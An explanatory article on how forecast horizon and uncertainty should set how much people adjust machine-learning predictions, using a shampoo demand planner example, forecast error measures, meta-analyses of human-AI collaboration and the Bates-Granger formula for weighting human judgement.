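# How uncertainty and forecast horizon should set human involvement in machine-learning predictions

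## The decision and its terms

Organisations use machine learning to forecast sales, company earnings, economic growth and the paths of storms. The software learns patterns from past data and uses them to make a prediction. Someone then has to decide whether to let people change that prediction and, if so, by how much.

Suppose a planner works at a shampoo company that supplies a large online shop. Her forecasting system predicts that weekly demand for one product will be 110 cases two weeks from now and 140 cases thirteen weeks from now. The warehouse will ship according to the first forecast, and the factory will plan production around the second. The planner thinks both look low. She can leave them alone or raise one or both, and if she raises either, she must choose by how much. Her decision should depend on how far ahead each forecast is and on why demand for this shampoo is hard to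 predict.

### Three degrees of intervention

How much the planner can do depends first on how her company has built the process. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment in retail demand forecasting, distinguishes three degrees of human involvement and relates them to a real six-step process. Software first matches the retailer's product codes to the supplier's. It then estimates the shares of a product's demand that come from this retailer and from each region, and uses them to forecast the retailer's demand. In the fourth step, it weights and combines the supplier's internal forecast and one from the retailer. The last two steps format the forecast and release it to the people who schedule production and distribution.

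Under *automation*, people choose, configure and train the algorithm, but they do not intervene in any of the six steps, and the model's prediction goes out unchanged. Under *adjustable automation*, people may change the forecast at a few chosen steps, in this process the share estimate and the blending. A planner could raise the retailer's share because of a special event in one region, or shift the blend because stock is short. Under *augmentation*, people and the model work together at every step. The planner also checks the code matching for missing records, corrects the retailer's forecast using her knowledge of the product category, and reviews the final numbers before they go out.

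These are points on a scale, and a company could also open one step or five. The *degree of intervention* includes both how many steps people may change and how much weight their judgement carries in the final prediction. Both matter because a planner with access to all six steps may change nothing, while one with access to only the last may replace the model's number with her own. An *override* is forecasters' term for a human change to the model's output before anyone uses it.

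### Horizon and uncertainty

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a prediction and the outcome it predicts. It is two weeks for the planner's first number and thirteen for her second. Weather forecasters call this interval the lead time. In supply chains, "lead time" usually means the delay between ordering goods and receiving them. That delay and the forecast horizon are related, because a forecast has to reach far enough ahead to cover the decision that depends on it. *How long should the forecasting horizon be?*, Manning's book chapter for demand planners, gives this advice and adds that nobody has time to work on forecasts three years out for every product.

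Errors usually grow with the horizon, but a forecast with a long horizon is not necessarily hard. Demand thirteen weeks ahead for an established shampoo may well be easier to predict than demand two weeks ahead for one that went on sale last month. *Task uncertainty* means how hard the outcome is to predict, and it has at least four sources.

Some of the uncertainty in a forecast is *random variation*. INFORMS's *Value Added Analysis* (2011), an article from the professional society for operations research, describes a forecaster who has to predict the percentage of heads when someone tosses 10 fair coins, then 100, then 1,000, every day. The only rational forecast is 50 per cent each time, and neither better software nor a more skilled analyst will improve on it. By the standard formula for the spread of a proportion, √(0.25/n), the typical miss is about 16 percentage points with 10 coins,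 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. A 20-point miss on the 10-coin toss is therefore no reason to change the next day's forecast.

A series with a *short history* may have a pattern that the data do not yet show. A shampoo launched two months ago has no previous summer or holiday season for an algorithm to learn from. For this reason, Revilla and colleagues treat any product launched less than six months ago as highly uncertain. More data will help in time, but until then a simple baseline may be sensible. F4SG's *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of slides from a forecasting workshop in Kigali, recommends a fallback such as the historical average when a series is too short, noisy or irregular to model reliably.

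*Information missing from the data* is the case that most favours the planner. Suppose she knows that the shop has agreed to a promotion in thirteen weeks' time, but nobody has entered it in the system. *Private information* is anything relevant that a forecaster knows and the model's data do not contain. Some of it can be added to the data. According to *Human judgment*, a chapter in an online textbook on demand forecasting, good statistical models can now account for promotions, since a company can record their length, discount and advertising. A salesperson's sense of a customer's mood is much harder to record. Revilla and colleagues also mention "broken-leg cues", a phrase from an old example in psychology in which a formula correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema every week, until the week he breaks his leg.

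In a *changed environment*, the old pattern no longer holds. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, describe how personnel managers at the bank JP Morgan Chase worked with a machine-learning system for a year to find reliable predictors of job candidates' later performance. The bank then automated the assessment. Raisch and Krakowski expect it to work less well in the future, because bankers will need data-science skills that the bank never used to look for, and the records of existing employees contain little about them. This is their projection, and nobody had observed such a failure.

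The planner's system does not sort its errors by source. Both of her numbers are point predictions, or single best estimates. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, argue that forecasts should be probability distributions instead. A distribution would show her how wide the range of likely outcomes is, but not necessarily why. The range could be wide because of randomness like that of a coin toss, or because she has only two months of sales data. Waiting for more data could reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

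### Measuring whether a change helped

Suppose the shop ordered 120 cases one week, then 100, 80, 100 and 120 over the next four weeks. The simplest forecast repeats the previous week's order, and the model did better than that over those four weeks. The planner, who always feels that the model forecasts too low, added 12 cases to its forecast every week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Bias | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute percentage error | Skill | Forecast value added |
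|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual orders | 100 | 80 | 100 | 120 | | | | | |
| Previous week's order | 120 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20.4% | 0 | |
| Model | 110 | 90 | 90 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 10.2% | 0.5 | +10 |
| Model plus 12 cases | 122 | 102 | 102 | 122 | +12 | 12 | 13.3% | 0.4 | −2 |

Each week's error is the forecast minus the actual order, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Some forecasters subtract the other way round, which reverses the signs. *Bias* is the average of these errors. The model's errors are +10, +10, −10 and −10, which cancel, so its bias is zero even though it missed by ten cases every week. The planner's errors are +22, +22, +2 and +2, so the planner's bias is +12.

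*Mean absolute error* drops the plus and minus signs before averaging, so misses in opposite directions do not cancel. The model's error is 10 cases and the planner's is 12. *Mean absolute percentage error* divides each miss by that week's actual order before averaging. For the model, that means averaging 10/100, 10/80, 10/100 and 10/120, which gives 10.2 per cent. A company can use the percentage to compare errors on a product that sells in tens with errors on one that sells in thousands.

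Mean absolute percentage error also has a serious flaw, which is that it rewards forecasts that are too low. Overshooting a small outcome produces a much larger percentage error than undershooting a large one. *Error measures*, a chapter in the same online textbook, demonstrates this with an ordinary die. The average roll is 3.5, but forecasting 3.5 every time gives an error of 71 per cent, while forecasting 2 every time gives 52 per cent. A person who cut every forecast from 3.5 to 2 would therefore appear to have improved it greatly while knowing nothing about the die.

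*Skill* is accuracy relative to a baseline. Among meteorologists, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists the usual baselines: random chance, persistence (assume no change) and climatology (the long-run average for the place and season). The previous week's order is a persistence forecast. The Australian Water Information Dictionary's *skill score* entry has the general formula:

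skill = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A perfect forecast has a mean absolute error of zero, so the model's skill is (10 − 20) / (0 − 20) = 0.5. This means the model removes half of the baseline's error. The planner's version has a skill of 0.4.

Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines *forecast value added* as the change in a performance measure attributable to a particular step or participant in the process. It compares the forecast each step produces with the one that step received. The model cuts the crude forecast's mean absolute error from 20 cases to 10, so its value added is 10 cases. The planner's changes then raise the error to 12, so the planner's value added is −2 cases.

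These last two measures are easy to confuse. The planner's final forecast has positive skill because it still beats repeating last week's order, but her contribution is negative. A company that compared only the final forecast with a baseline would not notice that she was making the forecast worse. Four weeks are far too few to judge her by. Gilliland cautions that small differences may be due to chance, and that a company should check that they are real before changing its process.

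### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Management researchers have mostly treated automation and augmentation as alternatives. Raisch and Krakowski define automation as machines taking over a human task, and augmentation as people working closely with machines to perform it. They start from three influential business books that favour augmentation. One of these, by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby, advises "don't automate, augment". Raisch and Krakowski accept that a company has to pick one approach for a given task at a given moment, but they argue that the choice can change over time. At the fragrance company Symrise, perfumers worked with a machine-learning system for two years, until the company considered the model robust enough to generate ideas for new formulas without them. The perfumers then worked with the machine on the neighbouring tasks, setting its objectives beforehand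 and choosing and refining formulas afterwards. A changed environment can also bring people back into a task that was already automated. Raisch and Krakowski think that either extreme reinforces itself. A firm that automates heavily loses the experts who could alter its processes later. A firm committed to augmentation keeps spending on human involvement, remains exposed to human biases, and may respond to failure by investing in more augmentation.

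That is a good argument against any permanent answer, but it comes from a theoretical essay with illustrative cases and no measurements of forecast accuracy. Raisch and Krakowski conclude that the best balance depends on things like a firm's expertise and environment, which doesn't help the planner decide whether 12 cases is too many.

Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a better forecast either. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets noted in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (2023) that judgemental adjustments to computer forecasts remain very common in demand planning. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), they pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products.

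In the shampoo example, the effect of the planner's change depends on its size and timing. When she adds 12 cases every week, the mean absolute error rises from 10 to 12. If she had added 6 every week, it would have stayed at 10. If she had added 12 in weeks 3 and 4 only, it would have fallen to 6. With the same access to the forecast, she could therefore have added −2, 0 or +4 cases of value. To get the +4 other than by luck, she would have needed a reason to treat those two weeks differently, such as a promotion missing from the model's data.

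## Does adding a person to a machine prediction help on average?

The planner needs a default before she considers why demand for her shampoo is hard to predict or how far ahead each forecast reaches. If people usually improve a machine's predictions, she should adjust them freely unless she has a reason not to, but if people usually make them worse, she should leave 110 and 140 alone unless she has a reason to change them. Researchers have run enough experiments on people working with AI to suggest a default, although few resemble demand planning.

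### Better than the person, or better than both?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing the combined performance of person and machine with different baselines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants had to detect fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for both tasks.

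| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Change from person alone | Change from the better alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people with both tasks. On the hotel reviews, though, the AI alone got more answers right than people did with its help. Only the bird task showed *complementarity*, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

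Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy" and a gain over the person alone "human augmentation". The second label is misleading, because a company can organise its forecasting as augmentation and get neither gain.

Complementarity, where the person and machine together outperform either alone, matters to a company that could use its model's forecast unchanged. The gain over the person alone matters more where law or safety rules out full automation, because the only choice is whether to give the person a machine. Forecast value added compares the accuracy of the planner's adjusted forecast with that of the model's, so a positive value indicates complementarity when the model forecasts better than the person.

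### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues began with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and yielded 370 separate comparisons. Some experimenters had measured accuracy, others error or quality, so the three researchers converted everything to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

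g ≈ (pair's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The effect size *g* is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means that the person and machine together scored about 5 points higher.

Against the person alone, the pair gained 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. Against the better of the two alone, it lost 0.23. The loss varied a great deal with the task and with who was stronger:

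| Pair against the better of the two alone | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 of the comparisons came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks are easier to divide between person and machine, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the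 whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

A demand forecast is much closer to a decision than to the other kind of task, because the planner and her model each produce a complete answer to the same question and she picks the final one. Strictly, it is neither kind, because it is a number.

The last two rows of the table matter more for choosing a default. The pair did better than either alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. People made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems, so their skill at choosing between the two answers would have mattered in almost all of them. The hypothesis fits the hotel-review and bird results, but nobody tested it directly in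 the pooled data.

The average of −0.23 is not a reliable estimate for any particular company, because an estimated 97.7 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error. The baseline is also slightly too demanding. It uses the better performer, chosen after the results are in, which will sometimes be the luckier one, whereas a company has to choose beforehand. That bias is probably small compared with a loss of 0.54.

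### A reply about learning, and a newer synthesis

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human supervision of AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. This bears on a hopeful reading of the 2024 results, that the losses came from older systems.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the design of the experiments instead. They went back to all 74 studies and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. In the typical study, participants completed a single session of about 30 trials without practice and never learned the right answers, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong. Ten of the studies did include conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

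With feedback, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. They found a larger difference when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both, it tended to do better (+0.30), although that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

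None of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern, although the effects kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues added each moderator from the original meta-analysis in turn. Their argument still gives fair reason to doubt that the 2024 average applies to planners, who see actual orders every week. They also warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. The planner waits thirteen weeks to see how accurate her longer forecast was, and by then much besides her judgement has affected the result.

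The original team's later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is much larger but covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that loss to 0.20.

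So newer systems have not ended the losses, at least on average. The 2026 figures still need some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measure the combination against the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI by itself. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline, though a second AI agent from another developer found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a further 30. They also excluded simple predictive models, and the planner's forecasting software may well be one. The result supports the older one mainly by showing the same pattern with quite different machines.

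In the newer experiments, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 data included only three experiments with such a division fixed in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The team also treats its 2026 finding as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Radiologists, judges and bankers

The findings of three studies of professionals seem to differ. AI predictions did not help radiologists on average, most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and bankers who had the final say over an AI's advice were about as accurate as the AI alone.

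Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an information experiment in which they varied what professional radiologists could see and measured how their assessments changed. AI predictions did not improve the assessments on average, but contextual information (the August 2026 version's term for private information) did. The radiologists could evidently use new information, but they had trouble using it when it came from a machine.

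Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on a scan and judges that it multiplies the odds by six. The odds are now 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. The AI then flags the scan, and its flag alone would also multiply the odds by six.

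If the AI's flag is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 40 per cent. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, and gets 80 per cent. That is correct if the flag is based on something quite separate, in which case a radiologist who gives it only half its proper weight gets about 62 per cent, which is too low. The same 62 per cent would be too high if the flag were based on the shadow. Counting the same evidence twice raises the estimate here and underweighting the flag lowers it, but the two errors cancel only by chance.

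*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people neglected the AI's advice. Its re-analysis of the radiologists' data suggested the same. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, a hospital should send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

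Experience may change how much people rely on a machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly everything. The fall in rejections does not show that the radiologists became more accurate, because it would also have occurred if they had merely become less vigilant.

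Judges are harder to study. A judge deciding on bail receives an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. If the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done while free, so researchers cannot simply count mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to estimate accuracy despite these missing outcomes. They applied the methods to pretrial decisions in one US city, with data starting in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

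Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These are percentages of judges, not decisions, so they do not mean that nine in ten overrides were wrong. Their evidence suggests that the successful judges used relevant private information more often and overreacted less to highly salient events.

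For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past personal loans to predict whether a borrower would default, using seven facts such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. It was right 73 per cent of the time on other loans from the same lending platform. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, drawn at random from a set of 24. For each loan, they gave an initial opinion, saw the AI's risk rating and then made a final recommendation on whether to invest. A correct recommendation could earn them ten euros.

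Of the 270 final recommendations, 30 per cent differed from the AI's. On average, the bankers' final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say does not compromise the quality of the advice, but the data, from only 27 bankers, do not rule out a loss of accuracy. The reported mean and p-value imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better.

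The bankers had a clearer effect on customers. In the second part of the study, 130 of the bank's customers made investment decisions before and after receiving advice. After allowing for differences in the advice itself, Yang and colleagues found that customers followed it 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. They report that this left customers better off. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew it came from both, which suggests that they were not responding to the idea of combined expertise. Based on a further online experiment, the researchers attribute most of the effect to emotional trust. The banker's involvement therefore had value even though it did not make the advice more accurate, but the same trust would have cost customers money if the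 advice had been bad.

### Forecasting world events

The bankers and the radiologists judged cases for which a model had plenty of earlier examples to learn from. Questions about wars, elections and commodity prices often lack such a record, so people might have more to add.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system built for a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From April to November 2019, participants answered 398 forecasting questions, such as what petrol would cost in Nairobi that November. SAGE combined the forecasts of its 547 participants with those of statistical models. A control group of 538 other people saw neither historical charts nor machine forecasts.

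The competition used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 70 per cent to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The best official method from SAGE, the hybrid system, scored 0.3065, about 10 per cent lower than the 0.3398 scored by the best method using only the control group.

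The winning method also drew on the control group's forecasts, and so had about twice as many people behind it, which means its advantage can't simply be credited to the machines. Benjamin and colleagues reran the competition with different parts of the system in place. A better rule for weighting human forecasts accounted for about 31 per cent of the advantage. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought this to 97 per cent, and adding the machine forecasts to the final average supplied the remaining 3 per cent. Some of SAGE's forecasters had already seen machine forecasts on their screens, so part of the gain from adding them may have come from the machines rather than from the larger crowd.

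A cleaner comparison comes from within SAGE, where Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see only historical data, to see the data with a model's forecast, or to use a version in which they could adjust the model. On questions for which the strongest model was available, combined forecasts from people who could see a model were 6 per cent better than those from people who could not. Adding machine forecasts at the final stage improved the combined forecasts by another 2 to 3 per cent. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own. The model's forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, which fits the idea that people need some expertise to know when to follow a machine.

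A hybrid shows complementarity only if it beats both people alone and the models alone. On 153 questions that the models could answer, the two main models did better than the average human forecast and slightly worse than the best combination of human forecasts. The improvement of 2 to 3 per cent from adding the machine therefore weakly suggests complementarity. People and machines also tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores, so a combination could beat both.

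Those machines were simple time-series models, which extend past patterns in a single series of numbers, and their near-parity with people in 2019 is weak evidence of relative skill now. Reports in September 2026 described the first AI win in a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a recurring tournament on a public forecasting site. The win ranks an AI system above the people it competed against, but testing whether human input could still improve the best AI forecasts requires scoring the same forecasts with and without the human changes. A rough expectation from the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues is that forecasters will probably do better with a language model as an assistant than without one, but that the pair will often do worse than the model alone if the model is already stronger than the person. However, the synthesis pools many kinds of generative-AI experiments and is not specific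 to forecasting.

### Why the averages conflict

Some simple accounting explains most of these results. Suppose a machine answers a share *a* of cases correctly. The person who reviews its answers corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Then

pair's accuracy = a + c(1 − a) − s·a

and the pair beats the machine only if

c / s > a / (1 − a)

To improve on the accuracy of a machine that is right 73 per cent of the time, a person must be more than about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The ratio must exceed 9 for a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 19 at 95 per cent. Someone who catches half the mistakes of a 95 per cent accurate machine still lowers overall accuracy if they spoil more than about 2.6 per cent of its right answers. A person whose judgement stays the same can therefore start to lower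 accuracy as the machine improves.

*Over-reliance* means accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong, which keeps *c* low. Yang and colleagues mention an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much became worse at screening job applicants. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the machine's answer when it is right, which raises *s*. The radiologists' neglect of AI predictions is an example. Telling people to trust the machine more or less will not necessarily help, because it tends to move both shares in the same direction. A radiologist who defers more often spoils fewer of the machine's right answers but also catches fewer of its mistakes. To improve both shares, she has to get better at recognizing when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

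The bankers' results show how hard that is. They changed about 30 of every 100 recommendations and lost 3 points of accuracy, so they must have corrected 13 or 14 mistakes and spoiled 16 or 17 right answers. That means about 45 per cent of their overrides were right. If the AI was right on 70 per cent of these loans, as it was on the ten that the customers saw, overrides picked at random would have been right 30 per cent of the time. The bankers apparently had some sense of where the AI was weak, but not enough to improve accuracy, since with only two possible answers more than half of the overrides have to be right.

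The bankers also saw only the same seven facts about each borrower as the model did, so they could add experience but no private information. Private information is the most direct way to raise *c* without raising *s*, because it bears on particular cases and gives people no reason to change the model's predictions in the others. On this explanation, the three studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest. The radiologists improved when they received contextual information, and the judges who beat the algorithm made more use of what they privately knew.

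Averages over people also hide differences in skill. If a court abolished overrides because the typical judge overrides badly, the tenth of judges who override well could no longer do so. In SAGE, the model's forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not the average one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, takes a similar view: whether a person and an AI together beat the AI alone depends on whether the person contributes something the AI lacks.

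### The default and its exceptions

The evidence supports automation as the default where the model has predicted better than the people who would adjust it. In those cases, the model's forecast should go out unchanged unless someone can give a specific reason to change it. A company can apply this default only if it knows which of the two predicts better. Where people have the better record, or where nobody has compared the two, the meta-analyses give no reason to exclude people.

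Using the machine prediction alone is a weaker default in demand planning than one might infer from the loss of 0.54. Most of the pooled experiments used short sessions and unfamiliar tasks, whereas planners know their products and work with them for years. The adjustments that Fildes and colleagues pooled helped for just over half of the products. This is not a strong case for adjusting every forecast, but a ban on adjustments would prevent many good ones.

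The clearest exception is when the person knows something about a particular case that the model does not. A general feeling that the model forecasts too low does not count, because the model's past errors would show whether the feeling is right.

People can also contribute without making the final decision. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and machine judgements is well documented to produce predictions that can outperform either alone. The weight given to each judgement is then calculated. A company can instead send some cases to people and the rest to the machine, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for radiology.

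Finally, a company may involve people for reasons other than accuracy. The law may require it, or customers may ignore a good forecast that no person has endorsed. The bank's customers are evidence for the second reason. A company that keeps people involved for these reasons should still check how much their changes reduce accuracy, since a banker can endorse the AI's advice without altering it.

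If the model has the better record, the planner leaves its shampoo forecast of 110 cases unchanged. She has a reason to raise the forecast of 140 if she knows of a promotion that nobody has entered in the system, but she then has to work out how much to add.

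## How to calculate the weight human judgement deserves

Suppose the planner forecasts 170 cases for week thirteen before seeing the model's forecast of 140. She could use either number or one in between. Choosing 155 gives her judgement a weight of one half, and choosing 146 gives it one fifth. The best weight depends on how large her errors usually are, how large the model's are, and how often both go wrong together.

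Bates and Granger published the standard way to calculate this weight in 1969. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), a reprint of their paper, they combine two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic, using the past errors of each, and conclude that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so a miss of 20 cases counts four times as much as a miss of 10. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recounts that both sets came from statistical methods, exponential smoothing and a Box–Jenkins model. But the algebra works equally well if one set comes from a planner.

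### The weight for two unbiased forecasts

Let *w* be the weight on the person's forecast, so that the model's forecast gets the rest:

combined forecast = w × person's forecast + (1 − w) × model's forecast

Suppose for now that neither forecast is biased. The model's errors have a standard deviation of *s* cases and the person's have a standard deviation of *h*, which are roughly the sizes of their typical misses. The correlation between the two sets of errors is *r*. At r = 1 the errors rise and fall together exactly, and at r = 0 the model's error is no guide to the person's. The variance of the combined forecast's error, which is its standard deviation squared, is then

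w²h² + (1 − w)²s² + 2w(1 − w)rsh

The last term is the cost of shared mistakes. If the person and the model overshoot in the same weeks, averaging their forecasts cannot cancel the overshoot. To find the weight that makes the variance smallest, differentiate with respect to w, set the result to zero and divide by two:

wh² − (1 − w)s² + (1 − 2w)rsh = 0

Solving for w gives the Bates–Granger weight:

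w = (s² − rsh) / (s² + h² − 2rsh)

Suppose the model's typical error is 10 cases, the planner's is 12 and the correlation is 0.2. The numerator is 100 − 24 = 76 and the denominator is 100 + 144 − 48 = 196, so her weight is 0.39. The company would move 39 per cent of the way from the model's 140 to the planner's 170 and forecast about 152 cases.

| Model's error (s) | Person's error (h) | Correlation (r) | Person's best weight | Combined error | Error with equal weights |
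|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.9 | negative, so use 0 | 10 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 13.2 |

The planner is less accurate than the model in every row, but she still improves the forecast in the first two because enough of her mistakes come in weeks when the model is accurate or errs in the opposite direction.

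The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, which is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The weight therefore has the same sign as the numerator, s(s − rh), and is positive only when r is below s/h. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) gives the general version, that both weights lie between zero and one only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. With errors of 10 and 12, the limit is 0.83. With errors of 10 and 20, it is 0.5, and the planner's weight in the last row is zero because the correlation there equals that limit.

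The formula's numerator is the covariance between the correction the model needed (the actual order minus the model's forecast) and the correction the planner wanted (the planner's forecast minus the model's). A company can therefore find the weight, w, by regressing the corrections its model needed in the past on the corrections its planner wanted and taking the slope.

At r = 0.9 the slope is −0.29, so the planner's corrections have pointed slightly the wrong way on average. Using a negative weight would mean lowering the forecast whenever she wants to raise it. That would reduce the error only from 10 to 9.9, and she would probably notice that her corrections were being reversed, so it is better to leave them out.

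### Bias, noise and private information

Few real forecasters are unbiased. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) used data from four supply-chain companies and found that forecasts were biased after planners adjusted them, and that planners used good news about demand much less effectively than bad news. The paper distinguishes *mean bias*, the average error, from *regression bias*, where forecasts systematically fail to track outcomes, for example by being too high when demand is low and too low when it is high.

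A company can try to remove both before it combines anything. *Human judgment* describes a correction named after the econometrician Henri Theil, in which the company regresses past demand on the person's past forecasts:

demand = a₀ + a₁ × forecast + error

It then puts each new forecast through the fitted equation. If a planner's only fault is forecasting 12 cases too high, a₀ is −12 and a₁ is 1. If a planner instead exaggerates every rise and fall, a₁ is below 1. There is some evidence that the method works, but it can fail if the bias changes as the planner gains experience, or if she learns about the correction and adjusts her forecasts to counteract it.

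The planner who added 12 cases to every model forecast contributes nothing after such a correction, because once the company subtracts the 12, her forecast is the same as the model's.

Other planners' changes contain some mixture of knowledge and noise. To see how the mixture determines the weight, suppose that the planner starts from the model's forecast and changes it. The correction the model needs has one part, *p*, that she knows about from private information, and another part, *u*, that neither she nor the model can foresee. The correction she makes consists of *p*, her judgement noise *n* and her bias *b*:

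actual order = model's forecast + p + u

planner's forecast = model's forecast + p + n + b

Let P, U and N be the typical sizes of p, u and n (strictly, the square roots of their average squares), and suppose that the three are unrelated and average zero. If the company has removed the bias, then

s² = P² + U²

h² = N² + U²

rsh = U²

The last line holds because u is the only thing that both forecasts miss. When these go into the Bates–Granger formula, U² cancels and leaves

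w = P² / (P² + N²)

If the company leaves the bias in, b² counts as extra noise and the weight becomes P² / (P² + N² + b²). With P, N and b all equal to 6 cases, removing the bias raises the planner's weight from one third to one half.

So the planner's weight depends on how much she knows that the model doesn't, compared with how much noise she adds. It does not depend on U at all. The invented products in this table show what that means for a company deciding where to involve people:

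| Product | Nobody can foresee (U) | Private information (P) | Judgement noise (N) | Model's error | Planner's error | Planner's weight | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 9.1 |
| More random demand | 16 | 6 | 6 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 0.50 | 16.6 |
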